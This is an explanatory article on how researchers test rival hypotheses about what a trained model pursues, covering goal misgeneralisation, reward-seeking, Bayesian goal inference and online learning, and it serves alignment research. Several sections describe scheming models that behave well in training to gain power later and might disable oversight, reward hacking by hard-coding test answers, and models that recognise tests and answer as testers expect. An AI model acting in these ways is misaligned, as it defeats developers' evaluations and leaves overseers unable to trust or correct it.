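# Testing Competing Hypotheses About What a Trained Model Optimises

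## Why a trained model's objective is in doubt

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out, rule by rule, what a system should do. A program runs the system on many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the system's internal numbers to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. For an agent that plays a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are button presses. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

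In reinforcement learning, the score is a number called the reward. Language models first learn to predict text, mostly from the internet, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In one common version, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model fitted to their choices computes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this learned reward as a surrogate for what people want, and the model being trained can increase the surrogate without giving people more of what they want. Another version rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as programs that pass their tests. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the major model families adopted this kind of reinforcement learning as a default step, starting with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

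The grader is whatever process does the scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI, uses the term broadly. It includes the reward model in training, the marking process in a test, and a monitor that watches a model after release.

Reward depends on what a model does, regardless of why it does it. Two models that give the same answers for different reasons earn the same reward, so training favours neither. A developer can therefore know exactly which behaviour earned reward and still not know what that behaviour is aimed at. Each proposed aim is a candidate objective, and there are usually several.

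### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to run these levels competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

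The goals "get the coin" and "move right" fitted the training levels equally well, and the agent learned "move right", which nobody had intended. It still got past the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system performs incompetently in an unfamiliar setting.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude baseline that only cycled through rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way. The agent's success rate therefore doesn't show that it had partly learned to go for coins, since the few extra points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall with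 the coin in view behind the agent.

"Move right" was only one of the remaining explanations, since the agent might have been heading for the wall. Both goals produce the same behaviour on ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It passed through all 114 times that it reached the wall, which is good evidence for "right" over "wall". But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, put the highest value on being at the wall, so the same rewards had produced different proxies in two parts of one system.

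More varied training can separate objectives that would otherwise lead to the same behaviour in training. Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But someone has to think of the rival objective first and build levels on which it fails.

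When several objectives fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, meaning their tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

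### Candidate objectives for a language model

A language model's behaviour can have far more rival explanations than that of an agent in a platform game. Suppose developers train a language model on programming tasks, grade it with automated tests, and find that it scores well.

The developers hope that the model does what they intend, and that it writes working programs because that is what they asked for. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes what developers intend from what they write in a specification. A long specification has gaps and unintended consequences, and where it conflicts with the developers' intentions, a model might follow either.

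The model may instead aim at whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, meaning that the model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They treat it as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on a rough sense of what satisfies users, while on tasks that resemble its training it might reason about graders.

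A proxy is something that merely correlated with reward in training, as running right did. Kokotajlo imagines an agent that trained partly on computer games and developed a drive to make score counters go up. If someone added a counter to its office chat program, the agent would get distracted from its work.

The most worrying candidate is a long-term goal that good behaviour in training happens to serve. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines models that understand they are in training and perform well in order to gain power later. Such a model might reason that poor scores would lead training to change its goal, while good scores would preserve the goal until the model could act on it. Almost any goal could motivate this, whereas the other goals compatible with good performance are much more specific. Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that, if the standard methods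 of the time produced a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that was aware of its own situation, it would perform well in substantial part for this reason.

The model may have no single objective. It may have learned several habits, each of which was rewarded in some part of training, such as writing the expected output directly into a program or flattering the user.

Kokotajlo's published document from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists possible goals for "Agent-3", an imagined system that can do the work of AI research engineers. For each goal, three forecasters, including Kokotajlo, gave a probability that it would feature prominently in the true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

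| Hypothesis | What the system would pursue | Probabilities from the three forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The goals in the documents, even against the developers' intentions | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| Developers' intentions | What the developers meant, even against the documents | 15%, 30%, 40% |
| Unintended version of either | The parts that stuck, or a convenient reading of them | 70%, 40%, 50% |
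| Reward or reinforcement | A high score on the training metric | 50%, 5%, 20% |
| Proxies and widely useful goals | Things that went with reward in training, including knowledge and resources | 50%, 80%, 50% |
| Other | For example, a role absorbed from science fiction, or the results of moral reasoning | 50%, 90%, 50% |

The forecasters also thought a mixture of goals was likely. In a weighted mixture, the system trades two goals off against each other in all circumstances. In an if-else mixture, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others. All three forecasters gave something of this kind a probability of at least 80%. Kokotajlo sees a small example in an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. On this reading, the agent learned to head for that corner and to go for the cheese only once it got there.

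These figures cannot serve directly as prior weights. A prior weight is the probability assigned to a hypothesis before anyone observes the model's behaviour, and the weights must add up to 100%. Each forecaster's six figures add up to 250% or more because several goals can be prominent at once, so anyone who wanted weights would have to include mixtures of goals as separate hypotheses. The forecasters also disagree considerably, with one figure for reward ten times another.

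### Why several motivations survive the same training

The behavioural selection model, which its author restated in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, is an attempt to explain why so many candidate objectives remain plausible. A "cognitive pattern" is a piece of a model's internal processing that affects what the model does. The pattern leads to an action, the grader scores the action, and training strengthens the patterns behind actions that scored well. Those patterns then shape the model's behaviour after release. To predict which motivations will drive a deployed model, one therefore asks which motivations cause the actions in training that do most to preserve them.

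Training can select for quite different motivations. A fitness-seeker wants to survive selection, or wants something close to that, such as reward. A schemer wants influence after release to pursue some further goal. A kludge is a set of habits that fits the training tasks. The best-performing version of each behaves the same way in training, doing whatever gets the most reward, including cheating when cheating is rewarded. After release, their behaviour diverges. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it had the chance, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a strategy so unlike anything in its training.

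If two hypotheses gave the same probability to everything a model did in training, observing that behaviour doesn't change the ratio between their weights, so the ratio has to be based on something other than the rewarded behaviour. For example, someone who started out thinking reward-seeking twice as likely as scheming will still think so after a million well-behaved episodes that both hypotheses predicted equally well.

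Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up by the same author, calls these other considerations implicit priors. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies everywhere, and training may favour that kind of simplicity because it reinforces a widely applicable pattern in more situations. But a schemer also needs machinery for checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal, and that machinery may degrade if training never uses it. Carlsmith likewise guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs whatever scheming gains in simplicity. However, a very large number of goals would motivate scheming, which counts in its favour. These arguments are hard to quantify, and Kokotajlo calls predicting which concepts a network will most easily learn as goals more an art than a science, so a cautious researcher would spread prior probability widely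 across the hypotheses.

How finely the hypotheses are divided also matters. An AI might care about reward over a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, or only about the reward that follows from its current action. When a single reward arrives at the end of a task, as is standard for language models, these two motivations produce the same behaviour. An AI might instead care about being the model that gets deployed, even if that means giving up reward. Redwood Research sees no special reason to favour the classic reward-seeker over these variants, so any weight someone assigns to "reward-seeking" has to be divided among all of them.

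Training favours the developers' intended objective as much as competing objectives only where the grader rewards intended behaviour. If some tests contain errors and the grader rewards programs that exploit them, a model that does what its developers want scores lower, and training selects against it. Developers can reduce this disadvantage through methods such as inoculation prompting, which gives the model instructions during training that permit the exploit, so that using it no longer counts as disobedience.

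The behavioural selection model leaves out the possibility that a system might change its motivations by reflecting on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* allows that such reflection could be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Motivations may also shift during deployment, as AI systems gain memory and better ways of communicating with one another.

### Whether reward is what a trained model pursues

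The most disputed candidate is reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denied that a system trained to get reward will necessarily make reward its goal once it is clever enough. Turner used "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

Turner's argument rests on what reward does during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action, and that processing concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button causes the strengthening, but it has never been reinforced for caring about the button, and seizing it would not help the robot bin rubbish. Nobody would expect the robot to end up pursuing blue walls because the room had them, and Turner sees no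 more reason to expect it to pursue the button. Turner also rejects the reply that training selects for agents that get reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people generally do not devote their lives to maximising it.

The coin agent fits this account well. The reward was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right.

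Critics replied in the discussion beneath *Reward is not the optimization target*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first approach. The two do equally well only if reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches are enough, because where people rate the answers, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes was closer to Turner. Byrnes pointed out that no agent explores every possibility, and that an agent that meets only cases where task and reward coincide may come to value the task, the reward or both. Byrnes would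 still have softened "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily". Chris van Merwijk thought the basic point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper that van Merwijk co-wrote.

Much therefore depends on how often reward and the task come apart in training, and on whether the model can tell when they do.

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These adjust a policy directly from the rewards it received, without building a model of the world to plan with. The restriction only partly protects the claim, because a policy trained this way can itself learn to track reward. For example, a network with memory might be trained to choose between two levers, receiving its past rewards as input, in a setting where the rewarded lever sometimes changes. If the levers are switched after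 training stops, the network can try the old one a few times, get no reward, and move to the other without any change to its weights.

Language models raise a difficulty that Turner explicitly left unanalysed in 2022. Unlike the robot, which had no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen, a language model learns the concept of reward from its training text before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore already reason about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning from the start. Turner has since withdrawn the argument that such reasoning would arrive too late, and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than before, but still thinks ordinary training will not produce it by itself.

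Turner does not accept that reward hacking refutes the original essay. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. In Turner's view, this shows a model exploiting a loosely specified task, but does not establish whether the model values the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the Apollo and OpenAI work. A model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker can behave perfectly wherever good behaviour is rewarded.

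This seems right about motives, but it fits poorly with the 2022 definition. A model that reliably hard-codes answers gets reward without completing the task, so it might well count as a reward optimizer under that definition. Part of the dispute is about whether the term should describe a model's motives or what it does.

Asking a model about its objective, or reading its reasoning, does not settle the question either. "This will get a higher reward" may be a loose way of describing doing well, a phrase repeated from texts about AI, or a sign that the model seeks reward as a means to some other goal. Højmark and colleagues also note that written reasoning often does not correspond clearly to the final action, so they changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how behaviour shifted.

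### What a test needs

A useful test puts the model in a situation where rival hypotheses predict different actions, and the researcher has to work out those predictions beforehand. Moving the coin distinguished the "coin" hypothesis from the "right" hypothesis, but distinguishing "right" from "wall" required a wall the agent could walk through.

Redwood Research discusses "honest tests" for language models, in which developers offer an AI real control over its own training process inside an isolated container and truthfully explain the situation. An AI that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. One that wants influence after release should hold back, since taking the reward might prevent its deployment. But the AI may not believe the offer, and then it could hold back under either hypothesis.

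More generally, a model's beliefs about its situation can hide its objective. An AI that recognises a test can give the answer it expects the testers to want, whatever its objective. Some pairs of hypotheses are even harder to tell apart. Højmark and colleagues observe that a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else both follow the grader as long as oversight is present. To distinguish them, a researcher has to find a situation in which the model believes that oversight is gone or no longer matters to any other goal it has. If both hypotheses predict the same behaviour even there, the researcher still can't tell which is correct.

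## Turning a candidate objective into predictions of behaviour

An objective alone is not enough to predict behaviour. Even if we know that the CoinRun agent seeks coins, which button it presses next also depends on where it thinks the coin is, what it expects each button to do, and how reliably it picks the action that best serves its objective. A hypothesis that assigns probabilities to actions therefore combines an objective with a model of the situation and a decision rule, which converts the value of each available action into a probability of choosing it.

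An observer can easily mistake a false belief for an odd objective. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone leaves the pizza in traffic, although nothing is wrong with its goal. An observer who assumed the map was accurate would have to conclude that the drone aims to leave pizzas on roads.

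With animals, people can usually assume the goal and work out the beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers cannot do this with language models, because they are unsure of both the models' goals and their beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived theoretical bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new setting from its behaviour alone, assuming that an internal model of the world guides what it does.

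### Two decision rules

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three corridors. Corridor A holds ten coins, B holds nine and C holds none, and the agent knows this. If the candidate objective is to collect coins, the three choices have values of 10, 9 and 0.

The epsilon-greedy rule gives the best action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the rest equally among the other actions:

P(best action) = 1 − ε

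P(each other action) = ε / (number of other actions)

With ε = 0.1, the agent enters A with probability 90%, and B and C with probability 5% each. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability 1 − ε.

The Boltzmann rule makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all actions)

The number β sets how strongly value influences choice. At β = 0 all three corridors are equally likely, and at large β the agent almost always takes the best one. With β = 1, the probabilities are 73.1% for A, 26.9% for B and 0.003% for C. With β = 0.1, they are 44.0%, 39.8% and 16.2%. The Boltzmann rule gives a slightly worse option a much higher probability than a far worse one, while the epsilon-greedy rule gives both the same probability. With only two options, the Boltzmann rule has the same form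 as the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of modelling choices between pairs of answers.

The choice of rule affects how much an observation counts. Suppose corridor B also holds ten gems, A and C hold none, and the rival hypothesis is that the agent collects gems. If the agent enters B, the epsilon-greedy rule favours the gem hypothesis by 18 to 1, because the gem hypothesis assigned this a probability of 90% and the coin hypothesis assigned it 5%. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the ratio is only 3.7 to 1, since nine coins are nearly as good as ten under the coin hypothesis. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it assigned to what actually happened. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

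In longer tasks, the value of an action includes what the agent can expect afterwards. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used the Boltzmann rule in this way to model how people infer goals from movement. Sixteen people watched animations of a mouse running to some cheese in a box with one internal wall. In one condition, the mouse passed through the same unmarked point on every run. The first run fitted a simple goal of getting the cheese as well as a more complex goal of passing through the point first, and viewers expected the mouse to take the direct route from a new starting place. With each further run, they became more confident that it would detour through the point. The model gives the simpler goal a higher prior probability, but repeated detours are more likely under the complex goal.

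Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, mostly relies on one of a few decision rules. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses perfect optimality, the Boltzmann rule, and a third rule under which behaviour is as random as it can be for the reward it achieves. Real behaviour need not follow any of them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference assuming perfect optimality is not robust to any error about the decision rule, whereas inference assuming the Boltzmann rule is robust to many kinds of error. None of the standard rules makes inference robust to a wrong model of how actions change the situation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a very mild error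 in the decision rule can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the danger with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, but an observer who assumes a decision rule in which impatience is the only bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

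A language model's mistakes may not be random either. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids described in text. In one variant, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, anyone who assumes an epsilon-greedy policy would dismiss as noise the moves that hint at a second objective.

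Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer models the irrationality correctly. For example, a perfect coin collector always enters corridor A, whether B holds nine coins or none, while how often a Boltzmann chooser enters each corridor shows how far apart the corridors' values are.

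### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a decision rule to assess whether a system has a goal at all. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting something from its mechanism and predicting it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the paper's terms, describing a system as an agent means specifying what it optimises, while describing it as a device means specifying directly which output follows which input.

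The same system can be described both by its mechanism and by a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves only maps positions to moves, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

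The test took place in a gridworld with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The system under observation could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters chose its moves.

Orseau and colleagues first built the agent description, which had four possible goals, one per balloon. For each goal, they worked out the best moves from every square and applied the epsilon-greedy rule. Since an observer does not know ε, they averaged the rule's predictions over every value of ε from 0 to 1. If there is a single best move at each step, this average gives the first best move a probability of 1/2, and after n best moves in a row it gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten best moves in a row then have a probability of 1/11, compared with about one in a million if the system moves at random. The goal mixture is the weighted average of the four sets of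 predictions, with a prior weight of 1/4 for each balloon.

The device description used no goals. A device reacts only to its context, which consists of its last move and the kind of square in front of it: a wall, an empty square or one of the four colours. That makes 24 contexts. With four possible moves in each, there are more than 10^14 fixed rules, as well as rules that are partly random. The device mixture is the average over all the partly random rules, and it can be calculated by counting past moves. In a new context, each move gets a probability of 1/4. If the system has made the same move n times in a context and no other, that move gets a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4).

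Finally, Orseau and colleagues gave the two mixtures prior weights of one half each and applied Bayes' rule. If G is the probability that the goal mixture gave to the whole trajectory, and D is the probability from the device mixture, then

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

The table below gives the results and each mixture's log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the trajectory. A lower log loss means a better prediction.

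| Trajectory | Log loss as a device | Log loss as an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, probability 1.00 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, probability 1.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, probability 1.00 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, probability 1.00 |
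| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, probability 0.92 |

Circling and wall-following repeat the same few contexts, so the device mixture soon learns to predict them. The slow route to blue took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as agent-like because a simple reactive rule is unlikely to reach that balloon. Another trajectory headed for magenta and then turned towards green, and it counted as agent-like only when the researchers allowed goals to switch.

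The 0.92 for random moves only ranks two poor descriptions of the system, which did not resemble a device in any interesting sense. Guessing each of four moves with equal probability gives a log loss of about 138.6 over 100 steps, which is better than either mixture achieved. The other verdicts also depend on which hypotheses the researchers included. The agent side contained four goals, so a system cleverly pursuing a fifth could have been classified as a device.

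### Why one rival should have no goal

Bayes' rule divides all the weight among the hypotheses being compared, even if none of them predicts the behaviour well. If Orseau and colleagues had left out the device mixture, the weights of the four balloons would still have added up to 100% for the system that ran in circles, and an observer might have concluded that it preferred one colour. But the goal mixture predicted the circling worse than random guessing would have, with a log loss of 37.48 against about 34.7.

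The simplest rival hypothesis without a goal is that the system chooses at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's goal-directedness as how much better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming a goal than by guessing uniformly. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards cheese 80% of the time, and reaching the cheese is worth +1 while missing it is worth −1. The Boltzmann rule fits this behaviour best at β = ln 2, where it predicts exactly 80%. Its average log loss is then 0.50 per choice, against 0.69 for a uniform guess between the two directions, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

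The measure also shows why success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a gridworld, an optimal policy scored lower, because more policies would have done well without pursuing a goal.

But almost any regular habit can predict behaviour better than uniform guessing, and a goal that correlates with the habit will then get some of the credit. A set of reactive rules is a stronger rival hypothesis. For a language model, the equivalent is the behavioural selection model's kludge of habits. Orseau and colleagues could define their rules over 24 contexts, but a language model's context is the whole text so far, so nobody can specify its habits as neatly. A test may therefore favour a goal partly because the rival hypothesis was too crude.

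The opposite error is to allow goals so flexible that they fit any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards taking the actions it takes, so scoring a language model against the goal of producing the text it writes would reveal little.

### The same behaviour from opposite objectives

Even when a goal predicts behaviour very well, a different goal combined with a different decision rule may predict it equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how to infer what people want, but their argument covers any policy. They call the decision rule a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy if the planner produces exactly that policy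 from that reward function.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Three such artificial pairs of planner and reward function are always available.

- The system wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy regardless.
- The system gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the most rewarding action.
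- The system has the negative of that reward, and its planner takes the least rewarding action.

The more troubling case involves sensible objectives. For any planner there is a perverse version, which treats each reward function as the ordinary planner would treat its negative. Pairing the perverse planner with the negated reward therefore produces the same behaviour as the original pair. For example, an agent that dislikes coins assigns the corridors values of −10, −9 and 0. If its β is −1, the two minus signs cancel and it enters A with probability 73.1%, the same as the coin lover with β = 1. Its behaviour matches that of an agent competently seeking coins, even though it is systematically failing to avoid them.

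The coin lover and its perverse twin behave identically in every environment, so observing more behaviour never changes the ratio between their weights. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, and an observer can resolve others by watching an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Since applying a planner to a reward function yields the policy, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three artificial pairs need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Turning a sensible pair into its negated version takes only two minus signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length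 does not solve the problem. The results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could be designed to encode the right pair in a single character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the artificial ones, since it has to specify which human choices are mistakes and by how much. This is less convincing, because if a system does compute its actions from an objective, that computation might be the shortest way to generate its behaviour, however much information it contains. But the problem of the opposite objective remains, because minimising the opposite objective would produce the same behaviour and take almost exactly as little to describe.

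The choice between the twins does not affect predictions about the current system. It matters once someone keeps the objective and changes the decision rule, because a competent planner would collect coins if given the coin lover's objective and avoid them if given the twin's. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by Paul Christiano, makes a similar point about learning from people. Even a complete table of what a person would do in every situation does not reveal what the person wants. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs an account of which actions were mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

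### Assuming competence

The perverse twin disappears if the observer assumes that the system is reasonably good at achieving its objective. With the Boltzmann rule, this means allowing only positive values of β. In the balloon gridworld, which has four moves, it would mean keeping ε below 3/4 when one move is best, because a higher ε makes the best move less likely than chance. Orseau and colleagues averaged over the whole range of ε, so a system that consistently avoided the best moves towards the red balloon could still count as an agent whose goal was red.

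Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be learned from observation alone. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

Shah and colleagues tested how much the assumption contributes. They simulated twelve kinds of agent in random gridworlds, some optimal and others short-sighted, overconfident or noisy, and trained a neural network to infer both the rewards and the planning method. They then measured how much true reward a planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. The average was 86.4% of the maximum when the network started out imitating an optimal planner, and 2.6% when it did not.

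The version that failed learned almost nothing about what the agent was after, but it was better at predicting the agent's moves. For the optimal agent, it correctly predicted 72.4% of moves on new layouts, compared with 63.6% for the version that had started from competence.

Shah and colleagues also tried assuming that the observer knows the rewards on some tasks and can study the agent's planning there. This recovered 89.5% of the maximum on average. In both experiments, however, the assumption was roughly true because the researchers had built the agents that way. Good test scores support the assumption that a language model is competent at the tested tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how competently it would pursue an objective the tests didn't measure.

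### Evidence from inside the system

Two systems that behave identically may still compute their actions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob, putting in the money needed to stay in the hand. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confident play, that his hand is stronger. Both explanations predict the call. If Alice were a program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated the odds of winning from the cards and called when they were good, or from Bob's play and called when they were bad.

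That works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program stand for. A variable labelled "probability of winning" might represent something else, and a neural network has no labels. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking for goals in internal states runs into problems of definition, just as inferring them from behaviour does, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

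*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a stricter standard. An observer may interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs only if they change as Bayes' rule requires when new input arrives, and may attribute a goal to the machine only if its actions are optimal given those beliefs. The beliefs can be false, so the pizza drone could meet this standard. But the observer must fully know the machine's internal workings, and the definition excludes machines that update their beliefs only approximately or act less than optimally given those beliefs.

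The evidence is rougher for actual language models. Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. Some of the matches may be coincidence, as there are only four possible moves.

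It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes recovered. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to change where it represented the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they intervened in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The prompt also told the model where to go, so its objective was known. The probes helped to separate false beliefs from poor decisions under that objective, which is easier than choosing between candidate objectives.

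## Weighting hypotheses by their predictions

Once each candidate objective has a decision rule, an observer can score the hypotheses by how well they predict the model's behaviour. The standard methods come from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory that studies predictions made one at a time, with feedback after each on whether it was right.

Suppose a coding model faces ten tasks on which the user wants one choice and the grader rewards the opposite one. The user might want a bug fixed, while a faulty test rewards leaving it in place. An observer considers three hypotheses, each with a prior weight of one third. "Serves the user" gives the choice the grader rewards a probability of 0.1, and "serves the grader" gives it 0.9. "Indifferent", on which neither the user nor the grader affects the choice, gives it 0.5. The model chooses what the user wants on the third and sixth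 tasks and what the grader rewards on the other eight.

### Predict, observe, update

On each task, the observer works out what each hypothesis predicts in that situation and combines the predictions into one. After the model acts, the observer gives the combined prediction and each hypothesis a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the prediction was. Hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight before the next task. Papers on online learning call the hypotheses experts and the predictor a learner, so the learner here is the observer, and the trained model only supplies the behaviour.

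Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, assume nothing about how the situations and outcomes arise, so their guarantees hold for the worst possible sequence. That is useful for studying a model that may recognise some tests and not others, because its behaviour need not follow one fixed pattern. But nobody can promise few errors on an arbitrary sequence. If the model flipped a coin on every task, any observer would be wrong about half the time. The theory therefore compares the observer with the hypotheses:

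regret = observer's total loss − total loss of the best hypothesis in hindsight

In *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class*, Sharma and Murthy (2019) call a sequence realisable if some hypothesis in the space gets every answer right. The best hypothesis then makes no mistakes, so regret is the number of mistakes the observer makes. If no hypothesis does, the observer can be wrong most of the time and still have low regret. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online outline of the field, points out that this happens when every hypothesis also makes many mistakes. A researcher who left all the good explanations off the list could therefore have very low regret and still predict the model's behaviour badly.

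### Eliminating hypotheses or only demoting them

The crudest methods require each hypothesis to predict a single action. The observer discards every hypothesis that has made a wrong prediction and uses any remaining one to predict the next action. Each mistake the observer makes eliminates at least one hypothesis, so if one of the N hypotheses is always right, the observer makes at most N − 1 mistakes.

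The halving algorithm instead predicts by majority vote among the surviving hypotheses. When the vote is wrong, the algorithm discards the hypotheses that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M hypotheses remain. The perfect hypothesis is always among them, so N/2^M is at least 1, and M is at most log2 N. With 1,000 hypotheses, voting reduces the worst case from 999 mistakes to 9.

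Halving works only if at least one hypothesis makes no mistakes. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, warns that the method breaks down once every hypothesis has made a mistake, which typically happens quite soon. In the coding example, halving eliminates "serves the user" after the first task and "serves the grader" after the third, although "serves the grader" would have predicted eight of the ten choices correctly. Halving can't use "indifferent" because it never predicts one specific action.

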